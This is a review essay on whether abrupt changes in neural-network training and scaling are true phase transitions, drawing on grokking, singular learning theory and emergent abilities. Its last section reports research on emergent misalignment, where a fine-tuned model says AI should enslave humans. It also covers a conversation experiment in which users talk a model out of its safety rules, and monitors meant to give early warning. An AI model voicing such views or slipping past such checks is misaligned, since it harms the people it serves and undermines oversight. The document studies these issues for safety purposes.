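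Hong and Hong take the agreement between their measures as evidence of a real transition. Their main measure is the variance of the number of correct words in each 21-word window of text, divided by the mean. This ratio is 1 for rare, independent events. For correct words it started near 1 and fell, while for incorrect words it started low and rose towards 1. They interpret this swap as a sign of new order.

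But the swap would occur even if the model chose each word independently. If a share c of the words is correct, the ratio is 1 − c for correct words and c for incorrect ones. When c rises from 10% to 90%, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The measures agree largely because they all follow the share of correct words. That share may well have risen quickly, but testing whether the rise gets sharper with size would require models of several sizes, which Hong and Hong leave to future work.

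*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the training of a much larger model, Pythia-1.4B, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The paper describes a text's internal representation with two numbers: how easily one can tell it apart from other texts, and in how many directions its tokens vary. The deeper layers of eight trained models end up in one region of these values, which Song and colleagues call the "working phase". Across 19 saved versions of Pythia-1.4B, the share of deeper-layer states in this phase jumped from almost zero at step 256 to the vast majority at step 512. The influence of earlier layers on a representation's next movement fell to nearly zero in the same interval.

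Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition, but they defined the working phase by where trained models end up, so any successful training run was bound to lead there. They made no measurements between steps 256 and 512, so a change spread smoothly over those 250 or so steps would look the same. A third quantity, the rate at which the paths of different texts through the layers converge, turned positive without a jump. The study shows that the model's representations were reorganized early and quickly, but one training run of one model is not enough to distinguish a transition from a crossover.

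Comparing networks of several sizes isn't enough to establish a phase transition if the measurement isn't valid in the limit of large network size. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) compared eight networks with 81 to 2,001 parameters. Wang passed each network's gradients through a rule in which large values spill over to neighbouring parameters and set off avalanches. The largest avalanche's size scaled as the number of parameters to the power 0.90 before the network learned its task, and to the power 1.20 afterwards. However, the program stops after 20 rounds, which limits an avalanche to 20 updates per parameter, so an exponent above 1 cannot persist as networks grow. The task was a logical function with only four possible inputs, and the networks saw all of them in training. Wang therefore observed abrupt learning, but not the delayed generalization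 that defines grokking.

### Plateaus and hidden progress

A steep training curve may also come from a plateau, a flat region of the loss where gradient descent spends a long time before leaving quickly. This can happen without many interacting parts. Suppose a network succeeds only when three numbers are all large, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three start at 0.01, they take 90 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 9 more to reach 1. On a graph, the growth looks flat for a long time and then jumps, although the same rule applies throughout.

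Something similar seems to happen when induction heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small transformer to 19 numbers and follows them through training. Three of them grow large and together form an induction head. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero, the loss curve was very similar but fell slightly earlier. Three numbers are too few to make a thermodynamic system, so in this network an abrupt fall in the loss does not require a phase transition.

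The three explanations of a steep curve predict different results when researchers change the experiment. Making the system larger sharpens a phase transition but not a crossover. The timing of a jump at the end of a plateau depends on where training starts. In the example, starting at 0.02 instead of 0.01 cuts the wait for all three numbers to reach 1 from 99 to 49. Lavie and colleagues point out that precise timescales can be calculated for both transitions and crossovers, so the time a change takes is not enough to tell them apart.

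A phase transition and a plateau can occur in the same system. Montanari and Wang (*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, 2026) trained a single unit to learn a function that depends on only one hidden direction in its input. They predicted that the unit would find this direction if it was trained on more than about 6.0 examples per input dimension. Success rates in simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions agreed well with the prediction. The best method known needs only 0.5 examples per dimension, so the threshold depends on the learning method as well as the data.

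Above the threshold, this single unit can also grok. With 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed high, and the unit turned towards the hidden direction only later. Montanari and Wang explain that gradient descent first reaches a nearly flat region. If there are enough examples, one downhill direction out of this region points towards the solution. After a random start in 5,000 dimensions, the unit's alignment with the solution is only about 0.014, but it grows exponentially along this direction. The slope becomes gentler as the number of examples approaches the threshold, so the delay grows. The sharp threshold is therefore in the amount of data, and the sudden improvement during training happens when the unit leaves the flat region. Montanari and Wang proved that the downhill direction appears at a threshold, but they used a heuristic argument and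 simulations to link it to what happens late in training.

If a jump is the end of a plateau, something should be growing before it. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found it in a transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. The network represents each number as a set of angles, like the position of a hand on a clock face, and adds numbers by combining rotations. It uses only a few rotation speeds, or frequencies. To choose an answer c to the sum a + b, it adds up terms of the form

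cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for the different frequencies k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1 alone, the next number on the clock would score 0.998, so the network needs several frequencies to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much the network relied on it during training. They removed the key frequencies from the network's output and calculated the loss on the training examples. Early in training, this made little difference because the network had memorized the answers. This loss then rose steadily, long before performance on new sums improved, so the network was relying more and more on the general method. Performance on new sums jumped when weight decay, which favours small weights, had removed most of the memorized answers.

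Such a progress measure has to be chosen well. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) uses "induction strength", the attention a head pays to the correct earlier label minus its attention to the wrong one. In the paper's experiments, this rose as the loss fell, so it showed which part of the network had changed but gave little warning. Nanda and colleagues' measure also required knowing the algorithm beforehand. Other measures don't require this, such as the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of nearly equally good weights shrinks around a trained solution.

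The gradual progress that Nanda and colleagues found is consistent with Bi and colleagues' result. Nanda and colleagues followed one value of p through time, whereas Bi and colleagues studied how the final state depends on the share of sums in the training set. The final state could have a sharp threshold, as in Montanari and Wang's single unit, even if every network past the threshold reaches its final state gradually.

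## Singular learning theory and stages of training

Singular learning theory defines phase transitions for learning itself, with theorems about when they occur. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe set it out in a book in 2009. It deals with Bayesian learning, in which the learner never settles on one set of weights. The learner starts with a prior φ(w), a probability for every possible setting w of the weights, and revises it as examples arrive. After n examples, the probability of w is proportional to

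φ(w) exp(−nL(w))

where L(w) is the average loss of w on those examples, in nats. This distribution, the posterior, has the Boltzmann form, with nL in place of energy and a temperature of 1. Any region of weight space therefore has a free energy:

F = −ln ∫ φ(w) exp(−nL(w)) dw

The integral runs over the region, and the region with the lowest F holds the largest share of the posterior. For the whole of weight space, F is the surprise of the data, which is the minimum of the variational free energy. Watanabe proved that for large n, under conditions that include a very smooth (analytic) loss,

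F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is now the lowest loss in the region and λ is its learning coefficient. The formula leaves out a term in ln ln n and others that stay bounded as n grows. The free energy is a borrowed equation, but the proof comes from algebraic geometry and does not depend on any resemblance between a network and a material.

### What the learning coefficient measures

Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum are very improbable, so a region's share of the posterior depends on the volume of its settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. If the volume within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε^λ, the volume at ε = 1/n is proportional to (1/n)^λ. The negative logarithm of this volume is λ ln n, up to a constant, so this term plays the role of entropy.

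In a regular model, every change to the weights changes the predictions, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum. For one weight with loss w², the loss is below ε when |w| is below √ε, so the range of such weights shrinks as √ε. For d weights, the volume shrinks as ε to the power d/2, so the exponent λ is half the number of weights.

Networks are not regular. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. A direction in which the loss stays flat adds nothing to λ. The table compares three losses with two weights each. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses the top and bottom rows as examples.

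| Loss near the minimum | λ | Share of volume left when ε falls to a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1/16 |
| (w₁ + w₂)² | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Now suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and solution B has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50. B fits the data better, but the weights have to be set much more precisely. The two free energies are equal when

0.01n = 45 ln n

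which happens at about 48,600 examples. The posterior favours A before that point and B after it. The odds of B over A are exp(0.01n − 45 ln n), so B's share rises from 1% to 99% between about 48,050 and 49,060 examples.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested the formula on a network with 18 weights and biases that squeezes six features into two dimensions. Each feature's two weights form an arrow in a plane, and in many solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the six features, with a loss of 0.0687 and λ = 7. A hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.0482 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon's λ is half a unit below the 9 of a regular model this size because rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the network's output.

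The formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at 601 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior, the hexagon became dominant between 600 and 700. This is good agreement, but it relies on an estimate of the bounded terms, without which the formula gives about 445. The formula also predicts a gradual change, with the hexagon's share of the two solutions' combined probability rising from 1% at about 335 examples to 99% at about 850, because the gap in λ is only 1.5. A Bayesian "phase transition" in this sense occurs when a different solution becomes the most probable, and it is abrupt only if the gap in λ is large.

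The formula also assumes that n grows while the network stays the same size. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that in some cases the theory gets even the rough size of the estimated coefficient wrong. One such case is modular addition, where networks often have far more weights than training examples. For that task, the post favors mean field theory, another method from physics.

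### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the local learning coefficient, which is λ for the neighbourhood of one trained solution:

1. Start from the trained weights.
2. Let the weights wander, by taking gradient steps on small batches and adding random noise, while a weak pull keeps them near the start.
3. Average the loss along the way and subtract the loss at the start.
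4. Multiply the difference by n/ln n.

The wandering weights roughly follow a Boltzmann distribution at temperature T = (ln n)/n, where n is the number of training examples. A direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance adds T/2 to the average loss, however steep it is. A direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power adds T/4, and a flat direction adds nothing. Multiplying by n/(ln n) turns these contributions into 1/2, 1/4 and 0, and their sum over all directions is λ. With a million examples, a rise of 0.001 in the average loss gives an estimate for λ of about 72.

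Lau and colleagues report that the estimates are accurate for linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the true values are known. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested smaller linear networks that pass 100 inputs through r units. For these networks, theory gives λ = r(200 − r)/2. The estimates followed a curve of the same shape, but with coefficients 13–14% too low.

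Polynomials are regular models, so their learning coefficient should be half the number of coefficients, but Lakkapragada's estimates fell below that. Two polynomials that agree on an interval are identical, so his suggestion that different polynomials can agree on a short interval cannot explain the gap. A more likely reason is that high powers of numbers below 1 are tiny, so changing their coefficients hardly affects the loss. The estimator treats nearly flat directions as flat, whereas Watanabe's theorem applies in the limit of infinite data, where even a slight slope matters.

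### From more data to more training

Watanabe's formula describes how the posterior changes as the number of examples n increases, with the posterior at equilibrium for each n. It does not describe how one network changes over time, which is what interpretability researchers mostly want to explain. In training, the dataset is often fixed while the network moves through weight space. With 100,000 examples, a Bayesian learner choosing between A and B would favour B throughout, so the formula does not explain why a network might stay near A for a while before moving to B.

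*Math for AI safety* (2026) says that singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a common workaround, treating the neighbourhoods a network passes through as the regions a Bayesian learner would choose among.

Some arguments link SGD more closely to the Bayesian posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) shows that SGD samples from a version of the posterior if steps and batches are small and the noise varies slowly across weight space. But this again describes equilibrium, and Chaudhari and Soatto found that real minibatch noise is almost zero in most directions. Lavie and colleagues point out another difficulty. A network trained without noise may stay stuck where it is, even if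 it trains forever. The Bayesian posterior instead corresponds to training forever with some noise and then reducing the noise towards zero, which always gives the network time to escape.

In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studied how uniform noise moves weights among solutions with zero loss. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, these solutions form two crossing lines. The coefficient λ is 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0 and 1/4 on the line w₂ = 0. Weights that start on the first line should wander until they reach the crossing, then stay on the second. Noise would therefore move a network towards solutions with lower λ, which may be why SGD finds solutions that generalize. Larsson has not proved that the actual process converges to this behaviour, and the analysis does not cover ReLU networks, because their loss is not analytic.

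Larsson's mechanism would explain falls in λ at equal loss, but when Chen and colleagues trained their small network, it paused at several of the polygons, and the estimated λ rose at each drop in loss. They proposed that transitions in training have Bayesian counterparts. Bayesian transitions need not have counterparts in training, because they never saw training go from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though they trained on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. If the bounded terms are ignored, a Bayesian counterpart exists whenever the loss falls and λ rises. A transition in which both fall would therefore count against their hypothesis.

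### Stages in transformers

Developmental interpretability tries to understand networks by studying how their internal structure forms during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among six orientations in interpretability research. In its best-known experiment, described in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the local learning coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages wherever the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model within each stage.

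| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token; the coefficient fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

They also found five stages in a smaller transformer that learned to fit linear relations from examples in its input. In two of them, the coefficient fell while the model kept improving on typical inputs and got worse on unusually large ones. Meanwhile, many weights in its last normalization layer went to zero. Someone tracking only the loss on typical inputs would not have seen that the model was becoming more fragile. These two stages seem to contradict Chen and colleagues' hypothesis, because the loss and the coefficient fell together.

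Similar stages appeared in runs with other random seeds. But Hoogland and colleagues call the comparison with Bayesian learning an analogy, and they don't show that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the model, which they leave to later work. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where the coefficient rose as regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) fell rapidly.

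Critics object that the theory has not predicted these events. Induction heads were already known, researchers looked for the other changes after the coefficient marked the boundaries, and almost any test for large changes in a network might have found the same stages. Defenders reply that in mid-2023 they used the formula to predict stages in which the loss stays about the same while the coefficient falls, and later found such stages.

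That is a prediction, but a loose one, because it doesn't specify when such a stage will occur or what will change in the network. The formula also doesn't explain why the stage comes late. At equal loss, a lower λ means a lower free energy for any number of examples, so a Bayesian learner would have preferred the simpler solution from the start. Hoogland and colleagues consider a full account of the stages in which λ falls an open problem.

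### A rate law for grokking

In December 2025, Lakkapragada tried to predict how long a network takes to grok, proposing that the time between memorizing and generalizing depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the two states. The proposal resembles the Arrhenius law in chemistry, under which a reaction's rate is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross.

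He trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, each on 40% of the sums. Among the 168 that grokked, the logarithm of the waiting time tended to fall as the change in free energy increased, as he expected, but with a lot of scatter. He then trained 60 toy models of superposition. In these the trend was upward, but it reversed when he used a cruder method to detect transitions, so he called this test inconclusive.

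Even the first result is hard to count as agreement, because the law as printed implies an upward trend on that graph. Leaving out the 332 networks that did not grok may also have removed the slowest ones. A more basic problem is that the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier, which the difference between the start and the end does not determine. Graphite has a lower free energy than diamond at room temperature and pressure, but diamonds last because the barrier between them is high. Lakkapragada lists measuring the barrier as future work.

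### Comparison with known mechanisms

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), Ji, Wang and Sun compared the theory's measurements with a mechanism they had identified independently. They studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, predicts the next closing bracket in nested sequences. By disabling and altering parts of the model, they found that 26 of its 144 components (attention heads and the layers between them) are mainly responsible for these predictions. They then measured how tightly the task constrains each component's weights at 154 points in training.

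At the end of training, components with higher estimated coefficients tended to be more important, as measured by disabling them, with a rank correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. To follow changes over time, Ji and colleagues used the average curvature of the loss, which measures how fast predictions change when a component's weights are changed slightly. Changes in curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's importance. But this was mostly a trend across the whole model, because replacing a component's own importance with the median over all components gave nearly the same correlation, 0.50.

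The number of constrained directions is closer to λ and more informative about individual components. Changes in this count correlated at 0.40 with changes in a component's own importance and at only 0.13 with the median. For the 26 bracket components, however, the correlation with importance was just 0.09. As these components became more important, their effects grew stronger in directions that were already constrained, so the count hardly changed. A monitor based on the count could therefore miss the growth of an existing mechanism.

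The standard sampling method also had problems in this model, because it moved each weight by several times its usual size, which changed the predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this made the result depend almost entirely on the pull. When Ji and colleagues kept the weights where predictions were preserved, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate, and corrections from the part of the theory that goes beyond curvature were typically about 0.03%. The number of constrained directions also kept growing as they lowered the temperature, so there was no single value to report as λ. So far, the study covers one model and one artificial task.

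### Choosing the training data

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used the theory to change what a network learns. They borrowed the idea of susceptibility, which is a magnet's response to a small field. Physicists can calculate this response from the magnet's fluctuations. Wang and Murfet let a trained network's weights wander and measured the covariance between the loss on each training example and some property of the network. This covariance predicts how the property would change if the example counted more in training. They then worked backwards from a desired change to the examples that should produce it.

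In January 2026 they applied this to Hoogland and colleagues' language model. They identified the tokens most closely linked to induction heads and retrained the model four times with each of four weightings of those tokens. When training ignored these tokens, almost no induction heads formed. Counting them four times made the heads form earlier and often produced three instead of one or two. Most theories would predict that a network doesn't learn to complete repeated sequences if training ignores the relevant tokens, so the method's contribution was to find those tokens automatically.

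In a harder test, Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to judge whether brackets were correctly nested. A network could fit all the training data either by checking the nesting or by just checking that there were as many closing brackets as opening ones. When two rules have equal loss, a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet therefore added examples meant to raise λ for one rule or the other, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset. They tested these networks on sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, which only the nesting rule rejects.

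| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on λ | Average accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| Added sequences correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end | Raise λ for nesting | Rose for nesting, barely changed for counting | 0.004 |
| Added sequences with nearly equal numbers of brackets, often closing before opening | Raise λ for counting | Fell for both, more for nesting | 0.497 |

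This work is a better answer to the objection about prediction than the stages are, because Wang and Murfet used measurements on existing networks to choose the data before they trained new ones. In the first case, all 100 networks learned to count, as the theory predicts. In the second, more networks learned the nesting rule, but the added data had changed the coefficients in an unintended way. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for a method based on small changes.

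A simpler possible explanation is that each set of added examples just made one rule more useful during training. Counting brackets is an easy way to reject a sequence that looks nested until two extra brackets at the end, whereas checking the nesting is an easy way to reject one that closes a bracket before opening any. Comparing the method with having a person choose examples on this basis would show how much the susceptibilities add.

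The results on the original data also suggest that training does not choose solutions as a Bayesian learner would. Some networks learned to count and others to check the nesting. By the formula, a gap of 1 in λ gives odds of 10,000 to 1 after 10,000 examples, so nearly all the networks would have learned the same rule unless the gap were very small. Wang and Murfet offer it as a hypothesis that SGD finds the solutions favoured by the posterior, which their experiments support but do not prove.

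## Sudden changes in capability and in misaligned behaviour

Developers test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, partly to find out what the next model might be able to do. These tests give little warning if smaller models show no sign of an ability that the next model has in full. Similarly, a model that behaves well at every check during training might still have a change in motives between two checks. Olsson and colleagues raised this worry about sudden changes in their work on induction heads, and "phase transition" has become a common name for such a change.

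A phase transition surprises only someone who doesn't know the control parameter or its critical value. Ice melts at 0 °C every time, so anyone who has measured that once can predict it. If the common crossing that Bi and colleagues found is genuine, researchers can use small networks to estimate roughly where larger ones will switch. For safety, it matters more whether anyone can predict a change than whether the change is a phase transition.

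### Abilities that appear with scale

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability of language models emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and compared its appearance to a phase transition. They listed 137 such abilities, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025). One of the survey's examples is three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

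Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Exact matches |
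|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of exact matches stays low and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even sharper. At p = 0.80, a model has a 56% chance of scoring zero on 50 questions, so testers would often miss the little ability it has.

The jump can still matter in practice, because a program with one wrong token may not run. A developer who tracks p can predict the jump, but the forecast has to be precise, since a rise in p from 0.95 to 0.98 nearly doubles the success rate.

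Berti and colleagues doubt that the jumps disappear under better scoring. They note that one of Schaeffer's graphs has a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. They also object to counting wrong tokens in arithmetic, because an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. The first objection is fair. The second is a reason not to measure arithmetic skill by this count, but the count can still be useful for forecasting a jump if it improves steadily beforehand.

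They also find Schaeffer's criterion for emergence too strict. It requires the range of scores across model sizes to be more than 100 times the median difference in score between one size and the next, and they suggest that a ratio of 20 might be enough. However, their example of a jump, with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, has a ratio of 8.5 and would fail to meet both thresholds.

Jumps that remain under a smoother score are better evidence of a sudden change in capability. Wei and colleagues had already found a few, including one in translation from French to English. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and still found jumps when they tracked measures such as the probability the models gave to the right answer in multiple-choice exams. Performance stayed near the level of guessing until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and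 the loss predicted performance largely regardless of a model's size. A developer can therefore watch the loss instead of waiting for a larger model.

In 2025 Xinran Gu and colleagues trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the data, a model memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, memorization jumped, and a jump also appeared in the loss. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model has limited capacity and does best to use it on web text until the biographies are common enough that storing them helps more. The best use of capacity then switches abruptly, as in the superposition example with two numbers.

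Sun and Wang, also in 2025, compared 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on another six, and found no sharp jump on any of them. This is weaker evidence against jumps than it seems from the number of models, because averaging across families of models that jump at different sizes produces a smooth curve.

### One recipe, two outcomes

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the dispute as Wei's position against Schaeffer's. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation. They trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, networks that differed only in their random seeds fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, while the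 most common result jumped from failure to success.

Suppose 30% of training runs produce an ability at one model size and 60% do at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 42% chance of seeing the ability appear in the larger model, and a 12% chance of seeing it disappear. The developer could not tell from either result how gradually the odds had changed.

The scoring rule does not explain the two groups, because they remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token. The team also found two groups in a language model with half a billion weights. They randomized its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times and trained each version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all versions scored close to zero. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all of them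 scored at about chance or better. The versions that failed had mostly not learned to answer in the right format, so the ability that separated the groups was modest. No one knows whether large models split in the same way, because training many copies of one is too expensive.

A split like this is a sign of a first-order transition, and Bi and colleagues had looked for such a split without finding it. But the share of successes rises gradually, which one would not expect in a sharp transition, so the split alone does not establish one.

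In the addition task, the first successes appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, before most runs succeeded. Training many small models could therefore give some warning about larger ones. If 5% of runs succeed, a developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

### Misalignment after narrow training

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, specialized dataset. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code as the answers. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Betley and colleagues call this effect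 emergent misalignment.

"Emergent" here means that the effect appears with scale, not that it appears suddenly. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50% in GPT-4.1. Even if it grows smoothly with size, a developer who had first tried the same data on a small model would have seen little cause for concern.

Within a training run, misalignment appears to grow gradually. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights, the log-probability of misaligned choices rose steadily after about step 40. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that in most cases misalignment grew logarithmically as the training loss fell, with some fluctuations.

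The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* nevertheless calls the effect "a distinct category of phase-transition". The argument is that the effect differs from grokking because removing weight decay made no difference and the effect levelled off when training continued beyond one pass through the data. These results are evidence against grokking, but they aren't evidence of a phase transition.

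The claim of a sudden internal change comes from other experiments. Rao, Gong and colleagues write in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) that in 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes. Turner's team used a rank-1 adapter, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adds the product of two vectors to one of its weight matrices. Training changes only these two vectors, so researchers can look for an abrupt turn in their path.

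Rao and colleagues tried to replicate this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also ran the cycle in the opposite order. These cycles test for hysteresis, in which a system follows a different path when a change is reversed. Every 25 training steps, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions, and another language model judged the answers.

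The first phase, on risky advice, made the model misaligned. Forty examples of safe advice were enough to realign it, and it then stayed aligned through a second round of risky advice. This apparent hysteresis came largely from a superficial difference between the datasets, since the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the third phase.

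They also compared the direction in which the adapter's vectors moved over the five steps before each point in training with the direction over the five steps after it. In the first phase, the vectors turned sharply at about step 200, but this turn did not match the changes in behaviour and did not recur in the later phases. Smaller turns occurred whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. As printed, however, the paper compares the turn in the rank-1 run with the behaviour of a run that used a larger adapter, which weakens this evidence.

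Rao and colleagues reproduced the misalignment, and they say their results do not mean the effect is absent. They tested only one model. Still, the internal turn is not a reliable warning sign if it can occur without a matching change in behaviour.

### Warning signs before a change

Some transitions do have warning signs. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) describes critical slowing down, in which a system approaching a transition takes longer to recover from disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. Scientists have looked for these signs before ecological collapses, climate tipping points and epileptic seizures.

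Suppose a system loses a fraction r of any deviation at each step and also receives a random kick. The correlation between successive deviations is 1 − r, and their variance is proportional to

1/(1 − (1 − r)²)

As r falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.95 and the variance grows almost eightfold.

Critical slowing down occurs even in this example, which has a single variable, so it is not evidence of a phase transition. It occurs whenever a stable state gradually loses its stability, which mathematicians call a bifurcation. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) calls a spike in the training loss a bifurcation only if someone can show that a parameter crosses a stability threshold. That is a good rule, because a spike can have other causes.

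A change that comes without warning can still be a phase transition, because fluctuations need not grow before a first-order transition. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) concludes that entropy-based warnings cannot work for the first-order collapses in its model.

In an exploratory experiment posted on a forum, a student looked for such signs in 26 long conversations with a model with 70 billion weights. In 14 of them the model had instructions never to use contractions, and in the other 12 the user tried to talk it out of its safety rules. It broke its instructions in 21 conversations, nearly always abruptly and most often around turn 10. The student found no spike in variance beforehand. But the recordings of the model's internal activity were five turns apart, so a typical failure had only one recording before it, and one recording can't show a rise.

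The student also reported that activity at turn 5 predicted eventual failure with 71% accuracy, which is 10 of the 14 conversations about contractions. Predicting failure every time would have been right in 9 of the 14.

Other proposed signals have similar problems. Hong and Hong found that their small model made more errors during its transition than in the preceding 100 epochs, and suggested that such measures could provide early warning, but errors that increase during a transition do not give warning before it. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), a signal changed about eight epochs before accuracy did. Accuracy then fell in one case and rose in another, so the signal did not predict which way accuracy would move. Each condition had only one run, and the thresholds were chosen afterwards.

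Signals designed for a particular failure have worked better. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied a failure in which a model starts repeating itself and continues until it reaches its length limit. They trained probes, which are simple formulas applied to a model's internal activity at each token, and set them to raise an alarm in at most 5% of healthy answers. In two of three models, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began. In the third, most alarms came after the repetition had started.

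The usual way of scoring such monitors hides this difference. A rule that only checks whether an answer has reached the length limit scores almost perfectly, although it can never give a warning. Farid found in smaller models that a loop becomes harder to leave as it continues, up to a limit, so an early alarm is useful. But when failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If 3% of answers fail, 1,000 answers contain 30 failures and could produce about 49 false alarms.

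*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used a known mechanism to predict when a small transformer would learn to complete repeated sequences. The induction heads behind this ability rely on another head that attends to the previous token, so Howe set an alarm to go off when that head formed. In 30 training runs, the alarm went off a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared. An alarm based on the loss gave only 50 steps of warning, and the model's early performance on the task contained no information about the timing.

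Howe then made the previous token useful for another purpose and prevented induction heads from forming. The alarm went off falsely in all 10 of these runs, but the false alarms disappeared when it also required a slight improvement in copying. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the length of the warning. The alarm still came about 84% of the way to the ability, so if it went off at step 5,000, the ability should appear at about step 5,900. To set such an alarm, a developer has to know which mechanism an ability depends on, and for most dangerous abilities nobody knows this.

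### How often to look, and at what

Whether a change seems abrupt depends partly on how often someone tests for it, as with the saved versions of Pythia-1.4B. More frequent tests would detect a change sooner, but they would give advance warning only if they measured something that changes earlier.

Gradual changes can escape notice too. If one in 1,000 of a model's answers is misaligned, a test of 400 answers has a 67% chance of finding none. Measuring the probability of misaligned answers directly, as Betley and colleagues did, can reveal an increase while they are still too rare to appear in a sample.

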